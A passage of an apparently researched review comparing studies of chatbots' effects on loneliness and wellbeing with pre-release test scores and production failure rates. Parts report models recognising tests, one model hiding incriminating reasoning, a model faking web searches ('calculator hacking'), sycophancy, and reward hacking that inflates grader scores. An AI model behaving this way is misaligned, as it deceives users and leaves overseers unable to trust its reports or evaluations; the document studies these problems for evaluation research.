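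Attachment was highest at moderate levels of relationship-seeking, around λ = 0.5, and lower at λ = 1, where the chatbot seems to have put people off. A pre-release test that counts relationship-seeking remarks would give the λ = 1 version the worst score, so a developer that toned it down to around λ = 0.5 could improve its score while making users more attached.

The topic of conversation had a small effect on emotional health. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. To find out whether the emotional conversations did harm or only lacked a benefit that the policy conversations had, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The policy group did better than these people and the emotional group did about the same, which suggests a missed benefit. However,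 the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so if those in the month-long study would have improved slightly anyway, the emotional conversations may have done some harm.

### Acting on a chatbot's advice

Transcripts rarely show whether people act on a chatbot's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked people afterwards. They had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% came back two to three weeks later.

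Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The rate stayed above 60% even for the most serious problems and the most consequential advice, so people seemed no more cautious when more was at stake. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The advice didn't make people feel better in the long run. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem had somewhat lower wellbeing than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In every group, about 6–8% of people had got noticeably worse on short depression or anxiety questionnaires. Without a control group, someone could easily have blamed the chatbot's advice for these cases. But the control group talked to GPT-4o too, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was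 better than none.

The 75.6% probably overstates the chatbot's influence. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice, although they had only chatted about hobbies. Someone who already meant to take up running can truthfully say they followed advice to exercise. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured decisions instead of recollections by asking participants to donate money after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person, or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations were about the same in all three groups. Donations may be unusually hard to sway, since many people already have firm views about charity. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a user's report of being persuaded as proof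 that the chatbot changed anything.

Luettgau and colleagues' results also provide little evidence about the effects of bad advice, because a safety filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone could read them. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful on later review, though without the filter 22 participants (nearly 1%) would have received at least one. The trial shows that people report acting on advice that is mostly sound. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), other experiments have found that people adopt moral advice much less often when the chatbot justifies it badly, so users have some protection, but it won't help much against bad advice with a persuasive justification.

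### Using AI more, or giving it up

Kirk and colleagues' trial, like the OpenAI–MIT one, had no randomly assigned group that carried on as before. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half continued as usual. The group asked to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone.

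In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that, in a sample of 12,365 people, those assigned to the conversations rated them as pleasant. A thumbs-up button would therefore have recorded a success, and a pre-release test might have too, if it graded the same replies as warm and appropriate.

The researchers specified their outcomes and analysis in advance in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). They didn't predict whether AI would help or harm. Talking about feelings might help people work through them or encourage brooding, and a chatbot might prepare people for real conversations or replace them. The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect an average effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. A trial this sensitive can find effects too small for most individuals to notice, so the direction of the results is better established than their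 importance.

The plan's main comparison counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they followed the instructions. This preserves the benefit of randomisation but dilutes the effect. If the instructions led an extra 50% of people to talk to AI regularly and average loneliness rose by 0.05 standard deviations, the rise among those people would be about 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.10. This assumes that the instructions affected loneliness only through the conversations, which may be wrong, because being told to think about your feelings every day could make you brood even without a chatbot. A third group that kept a diary would have helped to separate the effect of the conversations from that of daily reflection.

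A smaller trial did include a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 first-term university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by 9% in the group that texted a student and by 2% in each of the others, according to *Can AI fix loneliness?* in The Indian Express. The chatbot, which used GPT-4o mini, did no more to reduce loneliness than the journal, but it didn't make the students lonelier either.

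Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did the opposite of the French trial by taking AI away. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up all AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI. The evidence for the effect on loneliness is moderate (p = 0.03 at the end of the break and 0.02 two weeks later), and people who knew they were on a break from AI may have made a special effort to see friends.

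This trial is important for monitoring because 84.4% of participants mainly used AI for productivity. During the break, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot. If Marta had asked her sister to read her cover letter, they would have had a reason to talk. A classifier for emotional reliance would not flag a chatbot conversation about a cover letter, and neither would a pre-release test. Any social harm from such conversations comes from the human contact they replace, which the transcript doesn't record.

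Some studies do find benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports several experiments, which Knowledge at Wharton summarises. People felt less lonely after one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, and the improvement was about as large as after talking to a person. A chatbot designed to be unhelpful had no effect. The benefit also appeared when people talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week. Chatbots can also help with human relationships. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it.

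These results conflict less with the others than they seem to. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt soon after talking to a chatbot, while the French trial measured how they were doing after a month. A chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening and still make someone slightly lonelier over a month if those evenings replace time with friends. How people use the chatbot also matters, since using it to prepare to talk to an estranged sister is quite different from using it to replace her.

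### When a company changes the companion

When companies change a product, they sometimes unintentionally create something close to an experiment. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play from its companion app without warning, and in August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Because the company chose the date, a user's breakup or depression can't explain a change in a whole community's mood that day.

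Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, collected 30 such changes from February 2023 to May 2026, including shutdowns, new limits on chatting and replacements of the underlying model. For 19 of them there was a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit to analyse. Language classifiers labelled about 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. In simplified form, the researchers then fitted this model to the daily results:

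level = baseline + trend × day + controls + jump + new slope × days since the change

The last two terms apply only after the change. The controls are the levels of the same emotions on forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. These levels would also shift if, for example, a news event upset people generally.

On average, a change was followed by a rise of about 10% in the odds that a post expressed anxiety, 6% for stress and 11% for suicidal thoughts, although the estimate for suicidal thoughts was compatible with no rise. A 10% rise in the odds would take a rate of 2.0% to about 2.2%. Stress then tended to decline. The immediate jump in suicidal expression was larger when the change removed something that users relied on for the relationship. Loneliness rose more when the company did not help users with the transition, for example by letting them export conversations or use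 the old model temporarily.

These jumps may partly reflect a change in who was posting. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts a day, of which 20 express anxiety. After a change, 100 extra posts arrive from people who rarely post, and five of those express anxiety. The rate rises from 2.0% to 2.3%, a larger rise than the one Do and colleagues found, even if nobody has become more anxious. Simple word-based classifiers may also misclassify an angry complaint about a product as personal distress. Do and colleagues included only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction, except where users lost access entirely, so their average is probably worse than that of a typical update.

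A more basic limit of the design is that it measures the effect of losing a companion, not of having one. People grieve when a close friend moves abroad, even if the friendship was good for them. Distress after GPT-4o's withdrawal shows that some users were attached to it, but not whether it helped them or kept them from other people. To find out, researchers would have to check how the same users were doing months later, and Do and colleagues' data end after two weeks. Zhao and colleagues' participants did well without AI for two weeks, but they had agreed to a temporary break, and most had used AI mainly for work.

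Product changes reveal a harm that pre-release tests can't detect. A test of GPT-5 scores GPT-5's replies, but it has no prompts from people who have lost GPT-4o, and even perfect replies would not bring it back. Half of the 30 changes were made at least partly for safety or legal reasons, so the same update can improve a company's safety test scores and distress some of its users.

### Results for models that companies have replaced

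From August 2025 to September 2026, OpenAI's releases included GPT-5, an October update to it, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. That is a new version about every two and a half months. Most of the studies were short enough to fit between two releases, but recruiting participants, analysing the data and writing up the results took much longer.

| Study | Time covered | AI used | Published |
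|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2–3 weeks | GPT-4o, May 2024 version | November 2025 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Llama-3.1-70B, modified | December 2025 |
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | Participants' choice | 2026 |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | Participants' choice | 2026 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks without AI, 2 weeks after | Participants' choice | November 2026 |

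Luettgau and colleagues published their results 18 months after the date of the model version they tested, and three months after OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o. A model's name also doesn't reliably show what people were using. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that OpenAI reversed it within days, so two studies of "GPT-4o" a month apart could have tested noticeably different chatbots.

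A trial of one model therefore comes too late to help a company decide whether to release that model, but its results can still matter for the model's users. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made people more interested in AI companionship generally, and that interest could carry over to the next model they used.

Studies in which people choose their own AI have a different problem. Folk and Dunn's participants probably used several generations of chatbots over 12 months, so their results are an average across those generations. This makes the results less likely to go out of date, but they can't show whether any one model was better or worse than the one before. If a new model had halved the harm halfway through the year, the average would have hidden much of the improvement.

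Kirk and colleagues offer a way to apply old results to new models. They had GPT-4.1 grade the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to the same 100 prompts, then placed the models on the scale used in their trial. The typical 2025 model scored like their chatbot at λ = 0.28, not far below the level at which attachment peaked. Relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Anyone can grade a new model the same way to estimate how much attachment to expect, assuming it affects people as the modified Llama did.

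But this prediction relies on a pre-release test to link the old trial to the new model. If a developer trained its model to score well on those 100 prompts, the predicted attachment would fall whether or not users became less attached. The prediction is therefore no harder to game than that test, even though the trial's outcomes are hard to game.

Bengio and colleagues describe a broader version of this problem as an "evidence dilemma". They point out that evidence about AI's risks emerges slowly while the systems change quickly, so policymakers must either act on weak evidence or leave people exposed while they wait. For wellbeing, developers could shorten the wait by giving a new model to a random group of consenting users a month before everyone else. They could ask both groups about loneliness and time with other people at the start and end of that month. Developers would then have results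 about the new model before most people could use it.

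## Do pre-release tests predict behaviour after release?

Studies of users' wellbeing take too long to guide most releases, so developers rely mainly on test scores. A test of a chatbot's replies can't show whether its users will become lonelier, but it should at least predict how the released model will reply. OpenAI has published test scores and production results for several models, so the two can be compared.

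### One update, measured three ways

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to improve its replies in three sensitive areas. It measured the improvement with an automated test, estimates from production traffic, and ratings of answers by psychiatrists and psychologists. The table shows how far bad replies fell on each measure.

| | Test failures | Production failures | Undesired answers, as rated by clinicians |
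|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | About 80% | 42% |
| Psychosis and mania | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 65% | 52% |

Every measure improved in every area, so the test correctly predicted the direction of change. It was less reliable about the size of the improvement. For every 1,000 bad replies on emotional reliance before the update, about 60 would remain according to the test, and about 200 according to the production estimate.

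The clinicians' figures are lower still, but they compare the update with the older GPT-4o, while the test and production figures compare it with the August version of GPT-5. For example, if GPT-4o had given undesired answers 50% of the time, the August GPT-5 75% and the updated model 29%, the update would have reduced undesired answers by 42% compared with GPT-4o and by 61% compared with the August GPT-5.

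Disagreement among clinicians could also shrink the measured improvement. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15% of answers at random. Two clinicians would then agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), within the 71–77% range that OpenAI reports. If the true failure rate fell from 50% to 3%, these clinicians would count 50% bad answers before the update and about 17% after it, mostly because they would mark 15% of the good answers as bad. They would report a 66% fall when the true fall was 94%.

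The differences among the clinicians' three figures may be due to chance. The clinicians rated 507 answers on emotional reliance. If half came from each model and the share of undesired answers fell from 50% to 29%, the 95% confidence interval for the relative improvement would run from about 27% to 54%, which includes all three figures.

The test also used more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, while the production estimates came from real use. The production figure for suicide includes the effect of extra safeguards OpenAI introduced alongside the new model, so the model itself may have improved by less than 65%. The October figures support the claim that the update helped, but they aren't enough to work out how much the test exaggerated.

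### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method meant to forecast how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Tests made of hard cases aren't meant to do this. Williams and colleagues describe how the method works.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI draws a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. It cuts off each conversation after the sampled message, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, while a separate grader checks for each known kind. Each grader is a copy of GPT-5 Thinking with its own prompt. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the results with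 the forecasts.

If Marta had talked to GPT-5.2 and OpenAI had randomly sampled her message about their "evening thing", the simulation would keep that message and the earlier discussion of the cover letter. It would discard GPT-5.2's reply about people who make her feel guilty and have GPT-5.4 answer instead. If GPT-5.4 also agreed to substitute for her sister, the grader should flag the reply for emotional reliance. If OpenAI had sampled one of her earlier messages, the simulation would have stopped at the cover letter. Because the sampling is random, emotional conversations appear in the simulation about as often as in the traffic it samples.

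That traffic excludes users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, as well as conversations with attached files and those in ChatGPT's Temporary Chat mode. People with something painful to discuss may be more likely than others to choose a temporary chat. If so, both the forecasts and the production rates would be too low for ChatGPT as a whole.

### How accurate the forecasts were

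OpenAI tested the method mainly on GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. It forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, publicly registering its first forecasts on 6 March, before the release, and replacing them on 20 April after improving the simulation. Although OpenAI made the final forecasts after the release, nobody on the team had yet looked at the production results. OpenAI also reconstructed forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

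OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the three releases were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7. Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but anyone who knew roughly how common each kind of misbehaviour had been before could achieve a high correlation, because some kinds are always far more common than others. For example, GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies and wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested in about two.

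A stricter test compares the simulation with a simple forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues found that the simulation did no better overall than this forecast for GPT-5.4. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine more stable ones. Developers can't use this difference to decide when to rely on the simulation, because they learn which rates changed only after release.

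The simulation did better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts from production. In 13 cases across the three releases, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods gave a prediction. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the tests in seven (54%). The comparison covered nine categories of forbidden content, such as hate and self-harm, but not emotional reliance or mental health.

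Much of the gap comes from extremism. All four models had a perfect score on the extremism test, so the test predicted no change each time, and OpenAI counted these predictions as wrong. In production, the rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the tests were right in seven.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and then found 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay openings from its own real conversations. This splits the error into two parts:

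forecast / actual rate = (rate on GPT-5.4's own openings / actual rate) × (forecast / rate on GPT-5.4's own openings).

The first part of the error comes from differences between the simulation and ChatGPT's real software and tools. The second comes from changes in the openings between the two models. The largest errors came mostly from the first part. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI can therefore hope to remove the worst errors through better engineering, but errors from changes in how people use ChatGPT would remain.

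### A better test score and a worse production rate

The release of GPT-5.4 also allows a comparison on wellbeing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives earlier models' scores on conversations with simulated users. The table compares the failure rates implied by these scores with the forecasts and production rates from Williams and colleagues.

| | Test failures, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Production rate per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Production rate, GPT-5.4 |
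|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 4.7% to 1.5% | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 2.5% to 1.5% | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 4.5% to 2.3% | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Failures on emotional reliance fell by about two-thirds on the test but rose to two and a half times their previous rate in production. The simulation did not predict the rise either. It forecast a rate slightly below GPT-5.2's, but GPT-5.4's actual rate was three times the forecast, so assuming no change would have been more accurate.

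The other two rows, mental health and self-harm, show much less. The mental health category covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. OpenAI sampled roughly 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4, so the rates in this category correspond to at most about seven flagged replies for GPT-5.2 and 36 for GPT-5.4. Such a small difference in rates could easily be due to chance, and so could the fall in self-harm failures.

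The arrival of more attached users probably can't by itself explain why results got worse in production while they improved on the test. The production rate is the share of conversations in which the problem could arise, multiplied by the model's failure rate in those conversations. If the failure rate had fallen by two-thirds, as it did on the test, such conversations would have had to become about eight times as common between the winter and March. That is implausible, and it conflicts with Williams and colleagues' finding that changes in the openings account for errors of a factor of 2.5 at most. A smaller change in users could explain most of the rise if GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-5.2 in those conversations, but that would mean the improvement on the test did not carry over to real use.

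Other explanations are possible. The tests in the July card used recent versions of the older models, which may differ from those that produced the March traffic. OpenAI may also have changed the standing instructions that the model receives in ChatGPT. Finally, the simulated users are deliberately difficult, and GPT-5.4 might handle extreme cases better but mild ones worse. In that case, the test would fail to predict behaviour after release even if its scores were accurate.

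### Later releases in 2026

The July card includes a forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three GPT-5.6 models, from a simulation based on real conversations. The model's mental health failures were 95% lower than GPT-5.5's on the test with simulated users (0.9% compared with 18.0%) and about 40% lower in the simulation (0.02% of replies compared with 0.03%). As in October 2025, both the test and the evidence from real conversations showed an improvement, but it was much larger on the test. Failures on emotional reliance fell by 45% on the test, but OpenAI reports only two significant changes from the simulation of forbidden content: the fall in mental health failures and a rise in sexual content.

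OpenAI had planned to check each set of forecasts after release, but it couldn't do so fairly for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation so much that the later production rates were no longer comparable. When a new model comes out every few months, improving a measurement conflicts with keeping it the same for long enough to check it. A developer could do both by running the old version of the measurement alongside the new one for a release or two.

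In August, the test and production results differed in the opposite direction. OpenAI was replacing ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with updated versions of GPT-5.6. On the test with simulated users, the new Sol model's score fell from 0.989 to 0.961 for emotional reliance and from 0.967 to 0.901 for self-harm, so self-harm failures tripled. OpenAI considered only the self-harm decline statistically significant. In experiments with real use, however, it saw no increase in undesired responses in either area or in mental health. It released the model and said it would investigate the difference.

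Perhaps the test was too pessimistic, since few real users behave like its simulated ones. The experiments could also have been too small to detect the problem. If the self-harm failure rate was about 4 per 100,000 replies, as it was for GPT-5.4, an experiment would need about 400,000 replies per group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling. The card doesn't give the experiments' size or the rates they measured, so "no increase observed" is hard to interpret.

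By September, the test scores had recovered. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas on the test with simulated users. Astra also did better on a separate test of emotional reliance for users under 18, for whom the rules are stricter. But the deployment simulation in the Astra card uses OpenAI employees' coding tasks, so it can't confirm these gains in conversations about loneliness or distress.

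These comparisons all concern one company's models, and there are too few to give a general rate at which wellbeing tests succeed or fail. They do show that a change of a few percentage points on such a test, up or down, is weak evidence about behaviour in production. The very large improvements of October 2025 were clearly matched in real use, while the smaller score changes for GPT-5.4 and the August GPT-5.6 were not. A developer could reasonably use the tests to catch a badly flawed model without trusting them to rank two good ones.

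### Whether models recognise the tests

Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It seemed to recognise traditional tests mainly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled involved people trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

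A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it answers, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Such statements appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. In two groups of alignment tests, they appeared in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases.

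This experiment had no test sets about wellbeing, so it doesn't show how often models recognise tests with simulated users. Evaluation awareness is a possible explanation for the gap between GPT-5.4's test scores and its production rate, but there is no direct evidence for or against it.

Newer models may also recognise that they are in a simulation. In OpenAI's simulation of employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Coding is harder to simulate than conversation because another model has to invent the responses of the tools and files that the agent uses. The awareness didn't seem to explain Astra's better behaviour, since Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in cases where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test.

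This kind of evidence is becoming less reliable, though. The researchers can count only the cases where a model writes that it recognises a test, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. A low count could therefore mean either that a model did not recognise the test or that it recognised the test but did not write this down.

### What a single reply leaves out

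Deployment Simulation generates one reply per conversation. The older model wrote all the earlier replies, and no user responds to the new one. Suppose GPT-5.2 tends to steer Marta back towards her sister, while GPT-5.4 is slightly warmer and lets her keep talking to it. Over a month of evening conversations, GPT-5.4 might lead her to make requests that she would never have made to GPT-5.2. The simulation can't include those requests, because it starts from conversations that GPT-5.2 shaped.

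OpenAI tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in its forecasts. This is plausible for most of the 20 categories, since failures such as making up a fact happen in a single reply. But emotional reliance develops over many conversations, and a few more simulated turns would not reproduce weeks of use. The tests with simulated users let a conversation develop, but OpenAI has to decide how those users behave. Stamatis and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about safety tests for mental health chatbots, which mostly use small sets of simulated conversations with an unknown relationship to real users' language.

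The simulation also can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages, so it continues to use adversarial tests for rare and severe harms. Because the same graders produce both the forecast and the rate measured after release, a fault in a grader could affect both without showing up as a forecasting error.

Even a test that perfectly predicted a model's replies would not measure their effect on users. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot, and such a chatbot might never break a rule in its replies.

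### Public conversations for outside testers

Only developers have recent production traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether outsiders could do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators had offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the transcripts. The researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the failure rates with those in production.

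For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with the old WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75 with recent production data. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That makes them useful, but an outsider who relied on them to compare two models in one category would be wrong more than a third of the time.

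Outsiders can check for wellbeing problems more easily than for some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as hiding uncertainty, which are hard to judge without the model's private reasoning. Companies don't usually release that reasoning, but OpenAI's graders for emotional reliance and mental health don't need it, because the problem is in the reply itself.

The conversations are a bigger obstacle because about two-thirds of those in the sample had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People who had agreed to publish their chats were also presumably less likely to describe their loneliness or marriage. The sample of 100,000 is just large enough to detect a rise like GPT-5.4's, from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, but only if emotional conversations are as common in WildChat as in ChatGPT. If they are a quarter as common, the researchers would expect about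 three failures from the older model and eight from the newer one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behaviour in each model's replies to 10,000 prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked these models almost identically. This suggests that both methods measure something general about a model's quality or safety. The agreement provides almost no evidence about emotional reliance, because at GPT-5.2's production rate, 10,000 replies would contain about one such failure.

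A better public collection would include recent, longer conversations from consenting users, with several sessions from the same person. Developers could then publish how closely results on the public conversations match results on their private ones, as OpenAI did with WildChat.

### Testing the model and testing the app

Outside testers usually reach a model through its API, which lets software send prompts directly to the model. Most people use an app, which adds standing instructions and sometimes memory, search and filters. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by sending identical prompts through each to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On nine benchmarks, scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the app.

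Some of the largest differences were on a test of sycophancy. It uses posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, each paired with a version that reverses who was at fault. A model that sides with the writer both times is being sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better through the API than in the app, and one setting of Gemini 3 Flash scored 19 points better. An outsider testing through the API would therefore have considerably underestimated how sycophantic the chatbots in the apps were.

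Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that the app and the API ran exactly the same version of each model, so version differences may explain part of the gap. Adding versions of the apps' standing instructions that had circulated online barely reduced the average difference in scores. They also switched off memory and chat history where they could and started a new chat for every question, so a regular user's conversations might differ from the API results even more.

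The gap matters for developers' own tests too. OpenAI runs its tests for forbidden content on the model without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, so that they can't hide a flaw in the model. This is a sensible way to find faults, and it should make the scores worse than the finished product's would be. But the results on sycophancy suggest that the rest of an app can also make a model's behaviour worse.

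Testing the app directly avoids the problem, but it is slow and may break the company's terms of service. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 prompts every three hours. At that pace, collecting enough replies to detect a rise in emotional-reliance failures like GPT-5.4's would take about 78 days per model, roughly the time between OpenAI releases.

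## When a second signal exposes an inflated score, and when it fails

GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's emotional-reliance test but worse in production traffic. Without the production data, OpenAI would have had good reason to trust the test. But two measurements can agree because both are wrong in the same way, in which case the second adds only false confidence. Whether a survey or a production rate can check a test depends largely on whether their errors are related.

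### How selection inflates a score

Suppose a developer has several candidate models. Each has a true quality, meaning how well it treats people who are becoming attached to it, and a test score equal to that quality plus an error. The error covers anything that moves the score without helping users, such as a habit of mentioning friends and family in every reply. Quality and error are unrelated, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

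If the developer tests eight candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 2 on average. The winner is probably better than most of the others, but it probably also has a favourable error. Its expected quality is

score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error) = 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.

The other half of the score is error.

Now suppose the developer also surveys the model's users, and the survey result equals true quality plus an error, again with a variance of 1. If the survey's error is independent of the test's, choosing the model by its test score does not raise the survey's error, so the survey result averages 1. The gap of 1 between the survey result and the test score exposes the inflation. If the two errors have a correlation of r, the survey result averages 1 + r. At a correlation of 0.8, it averages 1.8, and the developer would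 think the test score was almost right, although half of that score is error.

Even with independent errors, one comparison isn't enough to detect inflation reliably. Survey results for models that score 2 on the test have a standard deviation of about 1.2, so about one in five would be 2 or higher and show no inflation. The developer would have to compare about 12 selected models to have an 80% chance of detecting the average gap, or about 75 if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. At OpenAI's recent pace, 12 releases take about two and a half years. Surveying more users per model would reduce only the sampling error.

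A wider search inflates the score further. The best of 1,000 candidates would score about 4.6 on average, and 2.3 of that would be error. More generally, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that when errors are rarely extreme, the overstatement caused by searching grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. This growth is slow, so a moderate search inflates the score by a limited amount.

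In this simple model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, which is optimistic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out the same implication, but in its experiments quality eventually fell as the score kept rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that pushing a measure too far can be either useless or harmful, depending on how often the error takes extreme values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reach a similar result without assuming that quality and error are unrelated. A wellbeing test could have an extreme error if, for instance, one stock phrase made the grader pass any reply that contained it.

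### Why two measurements make the same mistakes

A shared grader is an obvious cause of related errors. If one language model grades both the test and the production traffic, a phrase that fools it inflates both results. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation has this limitation.

Using several different graders helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent judges that k related ones are worth is

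k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independent judges would be expected to share fewer than one such mistake. The panel did no better than its best member.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors. Better graders won't necessarily solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Kohli's questions have little to do with loneliness, so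 the exact numbers may not apply to wellbeing tests.

A developer also can't find a shared error by studying the graders' scores more closely. If every grader gives 0.3 points too many to replies that mention family, the scores look the same as they would if those replies were 0.3 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that finding such errors requires an outside measurement, preferably one that works differently. For emotional reliance, that measurement could be users' reports about their lives a month later.

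Two graders can also share a definition of harm. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using a strong grader and a list of written criteria for each question. Three other frontier models then compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding faults.

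OpenAI's "not_unsafe" metric checked only for forbidden content, so it passed bland replies. Any other grader that applied the same policy to production traffic would pass such replies too.

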